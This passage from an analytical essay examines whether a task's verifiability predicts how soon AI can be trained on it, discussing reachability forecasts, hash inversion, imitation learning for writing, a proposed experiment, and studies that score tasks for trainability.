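Small changes in the assumed rate of improvement can greatly change when a task becomes trainable, even if the check stays the same. Suppose a developer can afford to train on a task once a model solves it in 1 attempt in 10,000, and today's model solves it in 1 in a billion. If each new model multiplies the success rate by ten, the task comes within reach after five models. If each multiplies it by three, it takes eleven. With a new model every six months, the wait is two and a half years in the first case and five and a half in the second.

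Success rates also do not rise automatically. Dubach's summary of a talk by Karpathy, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, cites the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that ability depends on what the laboratories choose to train on. Karpathy describes users as "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". A ten-year forecast of priors would therefore require forecasting commercial decisions. Dubach adds that Karpathy expects everything to become automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order. This is closer to the comparative version of the claim, which needs no forecast of priors as long as the success rates on both tasks rise together.

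Over a shorter period, a forecaster can use a stand-in for reachability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes such a forecast for software engineering. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on fairly difficult tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to verify and don't require much novel thinking. At 90% reliability, the predicted task length is more like hours or days.

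The forecast gives a date, a level of reliability and a size of task, so it can turn out to be wrong. Its exclusion of tasks that need novel thinking serves as the reachability condition, since a model can probably solve the remaining tasks by combining things it already knows. The exclusion would be meaningless if people decided only after a failure that the task had needed a new idea, so someone has to judge beforehand which tasks need one.

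### Inverting a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, a standard function. Inverting the function means finding a text that produces a given output. Anyone can check a proposed text almost instantly by running the function on it, but there is no known practical method for finding one. A blind guess is right about once in 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) attempts, so a computer making a billion billion guesses per second would need about 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years on average.

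If the output came from a real text, a solution must exist. As with the twenty-wheel lock, Wei's original claim then predicts that AI will find the solution if "possible" means only that one exists, and otherwise predicts nothing.

The search version and the two-way threshold version handle this case better. Cryptographers designed the function to resist inversion and have studied attacks on it since 2001. The evidence that a success is out of reach therefore doesn't come from AI's failures, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply here. Nobody has shown that a shortcut is impossible, so a model could still refute the estimate by finding one.

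As worded, the design version fails on the hash. A checker could score failed guesses by how many of the 256 bits they match, and this score would be fast, exact and finely graded. But changing one letter of the text changes about half of the output bits, so adjusting a guess that matches 150 bits is no better than starting again. A designer could also make the task easier by asking for a match on only the first eight bits, then nine, then ten. A random guess matches the first eight once in 256 attempts, but each added bit doubles the expected number of guesses, and practice with eight doesn't help with nine.

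A defender can require that the ranking or the easier tasks lead towards a solution, but the claim then depends on reachability again, as it did with partial credit.

As with the padlock, prior knowledge can make the same function easy to invert. If we know the text is a date of birth from the past century, a laptop can try all 36,500 or so possibilities in a moment.

### Learning to write without a good check

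By contrast, AI learned to write fluently early, although writing is hard to check. As Wei notes, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Researchers can measure persuasiveness by asking readers for their opinions before and after they read a text, but that is slow, and readers differ. Even so, GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs in 2020. The same family of models did far worse on a program with checkable requirements. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which describes the experiment with twelve models and a debate between AI systems, reports that GPT-3 quickly got lost when it tried to write the code.

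This counts against the part of Wei's law that makes ease of training proportional to verifiability, but not against his prediction about tasks that are easy to verify, because writing isn't one of them. Karpathy's account fits writing better because it allows for learning by imitation, though he counts that among the "weaker means". Imitation worked well for writing, where models had an enormous number of examples to copy.

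A defender might answer that imitation has an excellent check of its own. During pre-training, a model predicts the next piece of an existing text and is scored against the actual next piece. The score is instant, and it is continuous because it depends on how much probability the model gave to that piece. Developers can compute it for trillions of pieces. On this view, writing has all five of Wei's properties.

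If resembling human examples counts as a first success, then business strategy has first successes too, as does anything else people have written about, and the thesis can no longer explain why AI lags at business strategy. "Verifiable" can also become as empty as "reachable" if people apply it to whatever AI has already learned. The paper would do better to distinguish resembling human examples from succeeding at the task. An essay can resemble good essays and still be wrong, so I expect imitation to teach fluency sooner than accuracy.

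Whether a task is verifiable also depends on what information the checker has. Kim notes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking an answer to a competition math problem is easy with the answer key and, without it, almost as hard as solving the problem. Tasks can also be hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A result that takes a year to measure and one that experts dispute are both hard to verify, but a larger budget may help only with the first.

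### Designing a fair test

To test whether verifiability predicts the order in which AI masters tasks, researchers would start with a wide range of tasks, including some that only experts can grade. Raters who don't know how well AI does on these tasks would score each task on Wei's five properties and specify what information the checker may use. Other researchers would measure a model's success rate on every task before training. Experts would grade these attempts where no automatic check exists, but training would use only the check that is normally available.

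The researchers would publish both sets of scores, then train a separate copy of the model on each task with the same budget and record how many attempts it needed to reach, say, 80% success. They could then compare how well verifiability, the starting success rate and the two together predicted which tasks needed fewer attempts. The comparative version of the claim concerns pairs of tasks with about the same starting rate. If verifiability made no difference, the more verifiable task would need fewer attempts in about 20 of 40 such pairs, and would do so in 27 or more by chance only about 2% of the time.

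Matching the pairs is essential. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that language models' accuracy at solving a type of task correlates strongly with their accuracy at checking solutions to it. The checkers in that study were language models, but the pattern may also hold for automatic procedures. If so, verifiability could seem to predict mastery in an unmatched sample only because the checkable tasks were easier to begin with.

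Researchers could avoid the matching problem by using one task and deliberately adding random errors to its check. If the check marks 10% of attempts wrongly and the model succeeds half of the time, 90% of the passing marks belong to real successes. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about one passing mark in 112 does. The same error rate hurts the weaker model far more, so the effects of verifiability and reachability may not simply add up. A good experiment would test several error rates at each of several starting success rates.

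Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the starting rate and kept the check fixed, while Sun and colleagues varied the check but used a single starting model. No published study seems to have varied both over a wide range of tasks.

### Attempts to score tasks in advance

Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes a method that rates tasks on 18 criteria and compares the abilities each task requires with each model's strengths and weaknesses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which seems to describe the same work, reports that these comparisons can predict results on unfamiliar tasks. This is encouraging for estimating reachability without sampling. But the comparisons use finished models, so they may not predict what a model will learn from training.

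*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests verifiability more directly. It uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. GPT-5.4 inspected each task and rated it on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. Some factors concerned checking, such as whether an AI could easily find out its exact score while working, and others concerned prior knowledge, such as whether known approaches were enough. The analysis then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four leading models did than expected, given how long each task takes a human expert.

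Hardly any factor predicted the difference. The only one that did so in the expected direction was whether a model could solve the task with known approaches, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. This result slightly favours prior knowledge as the explanation, but it is weak evidence against verifiability. All the tasks could be graded automatically, so the quality of the check varied only within a narrow range. The checking factors were also about feedback during an attempt, while Wei's law is about feedback during training.

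The largest attempt covers the whole American economy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations, by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. The 43.9% of tasks that need a physical body scored zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight scales, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how easily software can simulate the setting and how long the chain of decisions is. The index is the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Two other models produced very similar scores for occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, although all three could share the same mistakes.

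The index doesn't include a starting success rate, and it mixes verifiability with reachability, since a long chain of decisions makes a first success less likely. The two would be hard to separate in these data anyway, because a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight scales. Tasks that rate well on one scale tend to rate well on most of the others.

The index makes different predictions from a measure based on what AI can already do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the index with earlier ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all tasks, its correlation with one common version of those ratings was 0.91, largely because both give physical work low scores. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation was 0.38 with that version and ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 with other versions.

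Writers and editors score high on the earlier ratings and low on the new index, at least for their non-physical tasks. Proofreaders, who also work with text but can check it against fixed rules, have the second-highest score of all 894 occupations. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the earlier ratings but high on the index. If the index is right, AI should improve faster from now on at the operators' work than at writing and editing.

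Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave the comparison with actual adoption to later work. Adoption would be an imperfect test of what AI can learn, because it also depends on wages, the law and the cost of building a training environment. A power company might keep its human operators for years after a model has learned to do their job.
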